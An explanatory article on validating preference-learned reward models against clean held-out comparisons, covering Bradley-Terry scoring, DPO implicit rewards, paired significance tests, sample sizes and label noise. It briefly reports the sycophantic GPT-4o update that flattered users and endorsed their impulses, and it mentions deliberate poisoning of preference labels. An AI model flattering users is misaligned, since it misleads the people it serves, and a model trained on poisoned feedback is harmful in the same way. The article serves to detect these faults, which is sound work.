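# Held-out preference validation: checking preference-learned models against clean comparisons

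## What does a held-out preference check compare?

Held-out preference validation tests models that learn from comparisons. Chatbot developers show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a model on thousands of these records. They then measure how often the model's predictions match the recorded preferences on comparisons that were not used in training. If the labels on these held-out comparisons are more reliable than the training labels, low agreement is evidence that the model learned unintended preferences from the training data.

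Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF because most people can pick the better of two answers, though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Training usually has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the responses that raters preferred. They then train another model, the policy, to produce responses that score well. The policy learns about the raters' preferences only through these scores, so errors in the reward model carry over to it. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models trained on unreliable labels, lists GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the systems whose training relies on RLHF.

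### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label recording which response the rater preferred. In an example adapted from Pan and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to 10 AM. Response A moves it to 10 AM, while response B moves it to 2 PM. Nearly every careful rater will choose A, and a label favouring B is an error.

The other example is harder to judge because both responses are reasonable. One offers concrete, practical help and the other offers sympathy. Raters will disagree, and a label favoring the sympathetic response may not be a mistake.

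The label is relative to what the rater saw. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Response A could misspell the attendees' names and still keep its label. Raters often give more detail than a choice between two responses. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no middle, which forced the rater to take a side. Developers then commonly reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

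### From scores to a predicted preference

To get from scores to a prediction, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to values near one, and large negative numbers to values near zero. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

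Suppose a reward model gives the 10 AM response a score of 2.0 and the 2 PM response 0.5. The margin between them is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater would choose the 10 AM response about 82% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this prediction, so a raw score means little on its own, and raw scores from two different models can't be compared.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels probable. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average over all training pairs of

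−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

With the correct label on the meeting pair, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If someone recorded the label the wrong way round, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. A pair pushes on the margin with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded label, which is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the wrong one. At this stage of training, the wrong label therefore pushes the scores about four and a half times as hard as the correct label would, and in the opposite direction. The formula treats a correct label that the model found unlikely the same as a wrong label it found equally unlikely.

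A language model can also learn from the pairs without any separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how. They began from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model, the language model as it stood before preference training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this aim gives response y to prompt x the probability

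π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and B and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What is left, β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], is the implicit reward: a score that anyone with access to both models can read off from how far training raised or lowered a response's probability. The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss then apply exactly as before. (Rafailov and colleagues call π₀ the reference policy. The reference model of a validation study is something different, a model trained the same way but without the suspect feedback.)

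If training raises the log-probability of response A in the meeting pair from −50 to −42 and lowers that of response B from −30 to −37, then with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.8 and −0.7. The margin is again 1.5, and the predicted preference for A is again 82%. But the trained model is more likely to write B, word for word, than A. The implicit reward measures how much training changed a response's log-probability, so a check based on it can count a pair as correct even when the model is more likely to write the rejected response.

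Separate reward models and implicit rewards can also rank responses differently after identical training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses were a handful of ways of agreeing. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. This was an artificial test with only eight distinct responses, and the gap was far smaller on real chat data. Still, it shows that a low score doesn't prove the labels are bad, because the labels in this test were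 fine.

### Preference accuracy

The usual summary of the check is preference accuracy, the share of validation pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. Ties need a rule. Razin and colleagues give half credit when the model scores both responses equally:

accuracy = (number ranked correctly + ½ × number tied) / number of pairs.

Suppose a model ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly, 40 wrongly and 10 as ties. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy is 77.5%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts a tied score as correct only if the two responses are equally good. Under that definition, accuracy in the example falls to 75% if no pair is labelled a tie.

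Reward models that output long decimals almost never produce exact ties, so how ties are scored seldom matters for them. It matters a great deal for a language model at the first step of direct preference optimisation, where π equals π₀, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair is a tie. Accuracy is then 50% if ties get half credit and 0% under the strict rule. Anyone comparing accuracy before and after training therefore needs to know which rule was used. Both rules ignore the size of the margin, which is one reason accuracy only partly predicts how a policy will turn out.

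### Ordinary splits

Accuracy measures agreement with labels, so its value depends on where the labels came from. The usual practice in machine learning is to set aside part of a dataset and train on the rest. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for editing unwanted biases out of reward models, is a typical recent example. It split a cleaned dataset of 66,850 preference pairs into 53,678 for training and 13,172 for validation, and used the validation pairs to decide how strongly to apply each edit.

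A split like this is good at catching overfitting, where a model memorises its training pairs and does badly on new ones, but it doesn't help detect a fault that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose hurried raters often chose the more cheerful reply without checking the time in it, so that in many pairs like the meeting example they preferred the 2 PM response. A random split would put these labels in both the training and held-out sets. A model that learned to rank cheerfulness above the correct time would match the held-out labels and score well.

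Held-out validation has been part of modern preference learning from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained several reward predictors and, for each, held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) as a validation set. To control overfitting, they adjusted the training so that the loss on the held-out comparisons stayed 10% to 50% higher than the loss on the comparisons used for training. If a contractor called two clips equally good, they recorded half a preference for each, and they discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare. To account for contractors' mistakes, their formula assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the difference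 in predicted reward. This assumption did not remove mistakes from the held-out comparisons, which came from the same contractors.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) ran a more demanding test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Both figures are respectable, since the training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The team also hired separate labellers who produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did.

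Testing on held-out raters as well as held-out pairs shows that a good score doesn't come merely from learning the quirks of particular raters, but the model may still have learned a bias that all the raters share. The five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and the extra labellers, though unscreened, came from the same vendors.

### Clean validation sets

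A clean validation set is a collection of preference pairs that are kept out of training and have more trustworthy labels than the training pairs. The pairs may look like the training pairs, but their labels are produced differently. Pan and colleagues name two practical sources for these labels: experts who audit selected pairs, and several people who each label the same pair.

They also explain why more ordinary data is no substitute. Their own setting is single responses marked good or bad, but the algebra carries over to pairs. Let μ be the chance that a true preference for A ends up recorded as B, and ν the chance of the reverse. Then

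P(label is A) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(A truly preferred) + ν.

Suppose 70% of the labels on some type of pair favour A. The labels may all be correct, with people divided 70 to 30, as they might be over practical help and sympathy. Or everyone may prefer A, as with the meeting time, and 30% of the labels are wrong. Both cases produce the same split, so collecting a million more labels would not distinguish them. A modest number of trusted labels would, because about 70% of them would favour A in the first case and all of them would in the second.

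Such a fault went unnoticed for some time in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated responses. Staff at Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools, found it by sorting the responses by rating and reading them. Some responses had the top score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. When the staff described the problem, they had narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a much larger effect, with the corrected ratings changing the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. An ordinary split of the faulty data would have left reversed preferences in both the training and held-out parts.

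Researchers who study label errors often get a clean set more easily by corrupting only the training labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flips labels in the training sets and leaves the test sets unchanged, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scores models trained on corrupted labels against a noise-free validation set. This method lets researchers control exactly how much corruption they add. But "clean" here means only that they did not alter the labels, so each study needs to justify how clean its labels are. The first paper uses UltraFeedback as one of its three datasets and takes the labels from that dataset's overall score, the field in which Argilla found the bug. Corrected ratings exist, and using them would make the test labels more reliable.

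### Three kinds of corrupted feedback

Corrupted feedback means training labels that depart from the intended preferences. Random errors, such as misread answers or wrong clicks, have no consistent direction. Shared rater bias is a tendency many raters share, such as preferring longer or more flattering answers, that the developers did not want the model to learn. In deliberate poisoning, someone plants or alters labels to teach the model a preference of their own.

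Raters are poor at catching errors in their own records. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". Because Wu made the swaps deliberately, the result doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice, but it does suggest that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard.

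There is evidence of shared bias in preference models already in use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs written to expose particular biases and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate would presumably be lower on everyday prompts, which aren't designed to expose these biases.

A better-known case is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users, but the trial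 relied partly on the same kind of ratings and so was open to the same bias. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for flattery, and the company released the update because the trial users had responded well.

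## How is the comparison run, and how many clean pairs does it need?

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a new batch of feedback, and it ranks 69% of the clean validation pairs correctly. The new labels may be corrupted, but it's also possible that the pairs are hard, training stopped too early, the prompts are unlike those in the training data, or the validation set's labellers used a different standard from the training raters. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes more generally that a model's score on a test usually means little unless it is compared with other models' scores.

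The choice of pairs alone can change a score a lot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a model must now pick the best of four responses, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the best accuracy was above 95% on the original RewardBench, but 70.1% and 64.3% on two other tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

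Unfamiliar text has a similar effect. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English and translated its test set into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.4% with the labels unchanged. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by about two points, and translating only the responses lowered it by more than six.

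The remedy is to score a reference model on the same pairs. Hard pairs and unfamiliar prompts affect both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of their effect.

The evaluators first write down what makes one response better than another, collect clean pairs labelled to that standard, and seal the set. Next they choose a reference model, score both models on the same pairs, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Finally they look at strata, which are subsets of the pairs defined by a feature such as topic or flattery. They should settle the measures, the strata and the alarm threshold before anyone sees a score, because afterwards it is easy to find choices that give the answer they hoped for.

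### Fixing the standard and sealing the set

The standard consists of the labelling instructions and a rule for turning several raters' choices into one label. The rule can change how well calibrated a model looks. If 70% of raters prefer practical help to sympathy in the earlier example, a majority vote will favour practical help every time. A model that correctly predicts a 70% preference will look underconfident against the majority label but well calibrated against individual raters' choices. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluators have to keep to one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends storing rubrics, thresholds and normalisation rules under version control with the reward model. If the standard changes, the evaluators need to rescore the reference model against the new labels, because its old score no longer applies.

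Sealing the set means keeping its prompts and responses, and close copies of them, out of training. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that picks among listed options, gives a practical method. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers compared each test item with its most similar training item by measuring the share of five-character sequences the two had in common. On average, 0.1% of test items reached a similarity of one half, and accuracy was no lower on the items least like the training data. Sealing also means limiting how often anyone consults the set, since repeated use makes it less independent.

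Formatting needs the same care. Chat models receive each prompt inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, lists mismatched templates among the faults that make the training reward rise while held-out quality falls, a pattern that corrupted labels can also produce. The guide recommends recording a fingerprint of the template and sending evaluation prompts through the same code as training prompts.

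### Choosing the reference model

Ideally, the reference model differs from the new model only in the suspect feedback. The starting model, the number of pairs, the prompts and the training settings should all match. Replacing the suspect labels with trusted ones for the same prompts is better than deleting the suspect pairs, because deletion leaves the reference model with less data, which can lower its score and hide the damage done by bad labels.

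*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this design outside preference learning. Kaplan fine-tuned language models on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of subtly harmful answers, and measured how the models' behaviour changed on unrelated questions. The reference was the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. One model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. Comparing with the untouched model would have attributed a 25-point fall to the harmful answers, while comparing with the reference gives 16 points. The test had only 35 requests, so the drop from 87% to 79% is within the noise, but other researchers have also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

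Often nobody knows which feedback is suspect. Developers can then compare the new model with the last release, or with a model trained only on batches they trust. This will detect a change but won't show that the labels caused it. If the reference model learned the same bias as the new one, both will fail on the same pairs and the difference will be close to zero. The absolute score is therefore still worth checking, though it is hard to interpret.

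Two models trained on identical data also differ a little, because training involves random choices. The statistical tests below compare only the two trained models, so they can show that one is worse than the other on pairs of this kind, but not that a second training run on the same feedback would be worse too. Checking that requires training another copy of each model with a new random seed. Kaplan did this for several of the fine-tuned models, and the copies' results agreed within their margins of error.

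Kaplan also ran a null test in which every model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. For one group of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is what chance predicts. A model's answers can vary even when it is set to answer without randomness. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an unchanged model at that setting and found that 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, the figure was as high as 2.8%, because rounding errors accumulate differently. A reward model should be steadier because it outputs a score instead of text, but its preference can still flip on a pair with a margin near zero. Both models should therefore run on the same machines with the same software.

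### Accuracy, log loss and calibration error

Accuracy doesn't account for the model's confidence, but log loss does. Log loss is the training loss from the previous section, computed on the validation pairs. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a log loss of 0.69.

If a later version of the model in the meeting example narrows its margin from 1.5 to 0.2, the predicted preference drops from 82% to 55% and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model still ranks the pair correctly. Log loss can therefore reveal drift before any ranking flips. However, a few confident errors can dominate the average. A pair ranked the wrong way round with a margin of 8 adds as much loss as 40 pairs like the original meeting example, and the validation pair may be mislabelled.

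Calibration error measures whether the stated probabilities are right on average. Evaluators sort the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |fₘ − pₘ|,

where ECE stands for expected calibration error, n is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, pₘ is their average predicted probability, and fₘ is how often the predicted preference actually occurred. If a fifth of all predictions fall in a bin with an average of 85%, and the preference occurs in only 70% of those cases, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the total.

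Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so if calibration is measured on how often the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 82% then looks 18 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. It also discarded training settings with a calibration error above 0.05 before choosing among the rest.

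A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average. For preference pairs, that means giving every pair a 50% probability, which doesn't help in choosing between responses. Calibration error should therefore be reported alongside accuracy or log loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error for RewardBench. Its baseline model had 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7%, while its best reward model had 90.9% and 5.2%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy and calibration error across the reward models on RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the link was much weaker for mathematics and precise instructions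 than for safety.

Some researchers adjust the probabilities before measuring calibration. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, converts each margin into a confidence of σ(a × margin + b). It chooses a and b using half of the test pairs and measures calibration on the other half. This makes the comparison fair to models that score on different scales, but it can hide drift. If a new model has become uniformly overconfident, a smaller a will correct the overconfidence, so it won't show up in the calibration error. Researchers looking for drift should therefore report calibration error both before and after the adjustment.

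### Testing the difference

Suppose the evaluators score both models on 2,000 clean pairs and get these counts:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 1,310 | 130 |
| Reference model wrong | 70 | 490 |

Of the 2,000 pairs, the reference model is right on 1,440, or 72%, and the new model on 1,380, or 69%. Whether this three-point gap could be luck depends on the 200 pairs that only one model gets right, since the models do equally well on the other 1,800. If the models were equally good, each of the 200 would be a coin toss, and the reference model would win about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √200/2, or about 7.1. It won 130, which is 4.2 standard deviations more than expected by chance.

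McNemar published this test in 1947. With b for the pairs that only the reference model gets right and c for those that only the new model gets right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (130 − 70) / √200 ≈ 4.2.

If the models were equally good, a fall this large would occur less than once in 50,000 comparisons. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 4.4 points.

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.72 × 0.28/2,000 + 0.69 × 0.31/2,000), or 1.44 points, and z is 3/1.44 ≈ 2.1. Chance alone would produce that about once in 50 comparisons, and many teams would dismiss such a result. This calculation is wrong because both models tend to get many of the same pairs wrong, so drawing an easy or hard set affects them equally. For typical language model tests, Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring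 this overlap overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

The formula for z is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when b + c is below 25. Kübler and colleagues always use the exact version. They count only losses as evidence because they want to detect models that got worse, and this makes their test more sensitive to declines. In preference validation, an unexpected gain is also worth checking because it may mean that validation pairs leaked into training.

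Log loss needs a different test because it gives each pair a continuous score instead of marking it right or wrong. The evaluators can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each pair, average the differences, and divide by the standard error of that average. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each pair many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

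All of these tests assume that the pairs are independent. If raters ranked four responses to each prompt, every ranking yields six pairs, and a model that misinterprets the prompt may get several of them wrong. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which assumes independence. For groups of m equally correlated pairs, the correct variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the naive one, where ρ is the correlation within a group. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.5, so 2,000 pairs give only as much precision as 800 independent ones. Kaplan dealt with this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

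### How many pairs?

The required number depends on the fall the evaluators want to detect, δ, and on the share of pairs where exactly one model is right, d. On each pair, the difference between the models' scores is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is close to d. Putting that into Miller's sample-size formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real fall of size δ four times out of five. For a one-point fall and 10% disagreement, n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 7,800 pairs. Using a separate set of pairs for each model would take about 32,000 pairs per model.

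| Fall to detect | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,700 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many pairs. At 80% power, the comparison misses a real fall one time in five, which may be too often for a safety check. Raising the power to 90% increases the first figure in the middle column from 7,800 pairs to about 10,500.

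Many published sets are much smaller than this. *RewardUQ* chose its settings on a validation split of about 1,000 pairs, which at 10% disagreement can reliably detect only falls of 2.8 points or more. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts that test precise instructions, so the smallest fall they can reliably detect is about 7 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for these limits, partly because earlier researchers had found standard test sets too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

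A team comparing two reward models needs labels only for the pairs on which the models prefer different responses, because the test uses only those pairs. Finding them requires no labels. The team can run both models on 7,800 unlabelled pairs and pay experts to judge only the 780 or so on which the models disagree, which cuts the labelling bill for that comparison by about 90%. The experts shouldn't know which model preferred which response. The labels won't give either model's overall accuracy, and they can't be reused to compare a third model.

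Kübler and colleagues suggest a more reusable shortcut. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of the questions never switched between right and wrong. Dropping those nearly halved the test but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 questions on which a compressed version of the model later differed from the original. The equivalent for preference pairs would be to drop those on which the reference model has a wide margin. I would be wary of that when someone may have tampered with the labels, because planted feedback could reverse a preference even where a model trained on clean labels has a wide margin.

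A result of "no significant change" also needs a figure showing how large a change is still plausible. Suppose the new model loses 105 of the 2,000 pairs and gains 95. Then z is only 0.7, but the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a fall of 1.7. Kaplan reports such results as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole interval. Here the bound is ±1.7 points, so a team worried about a one-point fall can't rule one out.

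### Many strata and many checkpoints

An overall score can hide a fault confined to one kind of pair. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 pairs compare a flattering response with a franker, better one. On these the new model loses 30 and gains 10, so its accuracy falls by ten points. On the other 1,800 it loses 80 and gains 80. Overall accuracy falls by only one point and z is 1.4, which looks like noise, but z for the flattery pairs alone is 3.2. Kaplan saw the same pattern in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, where two shifted clearly but the combined score didn't move.

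Testing many strata makes false alarms more likely, however. With 20 independent strata and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each stratum needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) of 0.25% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The flattery stratum would pass, with a p-value of about 0.16%.

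The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the strata it flags, which suits a team choosing which pairs to read by hand. Holm's method is better when a single flagged stratum would block a release.

Either correction must cover every comparison the team made, including any it leaves out of the write-up. *evalci* applies its corrections to all comparisons by default. *IRTIQA* (2026), a study of AI agents in English and Urdu, uses small families of tests, applying Holm's method to three language comparisons at a time. That is reasonable if the researchers choose the families in advance, but splitting 20 strata into many small families would bring back most of the false alarms.

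Small strata have little statistical power. A stratum of 100 pairs with 10% disagreement has about ten informative pairs. If the new model loses nine and gains one, the exact probability of a result at least that lopsided in the same direction is 1.1%, well above the 0.25% threshold. Only a 10–0 result would meet it. A few large strata chosen for good reasons are therefore more useful than dozens of small ones.

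Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results across subsets into one verdict. Pooling all the disagreements works best when a model has become slightly worse on every subset. Taking the largest standardised fall, and simulating how large it would be by chance, works best when the model has become worse on only one. Fisher's method combines the subsets' p-values and does fairly well in both cases. If a team flags a decline whenever any of the three methods gives a p-value below 5%, the overall false alarm rate is at most 15%, and it was usually lower in their simulations.

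A stratum that stands out in an exploratory search deserves a second test on new pairs. After the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote fresh questions for the two behaviours that had shifted. The estimated fall in one shrank from about 18 points to 12, as expected when researchers select a result because it was large.

Testing successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, raises the same problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, computed a reward score on held-out prompts every five training steps. If a team tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. It is below the 64% expected from independent tests, because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same errors. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% and raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.0.

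With a sequential test, the team can check the results as often as it likes while new pairs keep arriving. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built one in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* by betting against the claim that nothing has changed. A simple version for preference pairs starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by 30% after each loss, where the new model gets a pair wrong that the reference model gets right, and shrinks by 30% after each gain, where the reverse happens. If the models are equally good, the expected stake stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the team can raise the alarm at 20 however often it has checked. In the worked example, with losses and gains spread evenly through the sequence, the stake would reach 20 after about 66 disagreements, or roughly 660 pairs.

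The published test is more elaborate and compares scores for behaviour such as toxicity. Richter and colleagues used it on models whose safety training they had deliberately removed. It detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. The guarantee depends on new data, so it doesn't cover rerunning the same sealed pairs at every checkpoint.

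### Setting the alarm

The 5% level is only a convention. A false alarm might cost a week's delay, while a miss might put a flattering chatbot in front of millions of people. If a team can put rough figures on these costs, it can work out a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, π the probability before the test that the model has drifted, δ the size of fall that matters, and s the standard error of the measured fall. Assuming that the true fall is either zero or δ, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

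t = δ/2 + (s²/δ) · ln[F(1 − π) / (Mπ)].

With equal costs and even odds, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between no change and δ. Costlier misses lower it, and rarer drift raises it. For 2,000 pairs with 10% disagreement, s is about 0.7 points. If a two-point fall matters and one new model in ten has drifted, the results are:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Raise the alarm at a fall of | False alarms when nothing changed | Misses when accuracy fell two points |
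|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5 points | 1% | 26% |
| 10 times | 1.0 point | 8% | 7% |
| 100 times | 0.4 points | 29% | 1% |

The conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors would be 1.4 points here, which is close to the first row. A team that uses it treats a miss as hardly worse than a false alarm. In the last row, the check would wrongly flag nearly three in ten sound models. If that is too many, the team needs more pairs, because moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

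Rules of thumb that ignore the size of the set do badly. Kübler and colleagues tested two of them on compressed language models. One rule flags a model if its accuracy falls by more than two points, and the other flags it if at least 5% of its answers switch between right and wrong. One compressed model lost 0.8 points across about 25,000 questions. The paired test gave a p-value below one in 50,000 for this loss, but the accuracy rule did not flag it. Another model lost no accuracy, but 8.7% of its answers switched, compared with 9.0% for the first model, so the switching rule would have flagged it.

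A very large set creates the opposite problem: even trivial falls become statistically significant. *Maya a1* required both a p-value below 1% and a difference of at least five points, and set both limits before computing the results they applied to. Five points would be far too coarse for many preference checks, but requiring both conditions is sensible. Richter and colleagues similarly include a tolerance in their test that sets how much change to accept.

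Teams can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the first alarm lead only to a second test, on fresh pairs and with newly trained copies of both models. A false alarm then takes some labelling and computing time instead of delaying a release, so the threshold for the first alarm can be low.

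## What do random errors and shared rater biases do to the score?

The damage from wrong training labels depends on which comparisons they affect as well as how many there are. Random errors largely cancel out given enough data, but errors that many raters share all push the model in the same direction, and collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't help.

### Random flips

Suppose every training label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, and that raters truly prefer response A with probability p. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and nothing went wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the rater preferred B and an error reversed the label, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

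p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If raters prefer A with probability p and a fraction ε of labels flip, a model with ample data learns p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p instead of p. This is the formula from Pan and colleagues with both error rates set to ε. For example, if raters prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, the model learns 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the ranking:

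p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the response that was ahead stays ahead. Its lead shrinks, though. For a pair on which raters prefer A 90% of the time, the effects are:

| Labels flipped | Learned preference for A | Margin | Accuracy on clean labels | Log loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 90% | 0.35 |
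| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 90% | 0.48 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 90% | 0.58 |

The clean labels here are individual raters' choices, so even a perfect model reaches only 90% accuracy. With 40% of the training labels wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the margin shrinks by 85% and the predicted probability is 32 percentage points too low, which a team tracking only accuracy would miss.

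Random flips also limit the margin. Even if every rater would choose A, the model learns a preference of 1 − ε, so its margin can't exceed ln[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 with 20% flips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to ε = 5% because half of the random answers are correct by chance.

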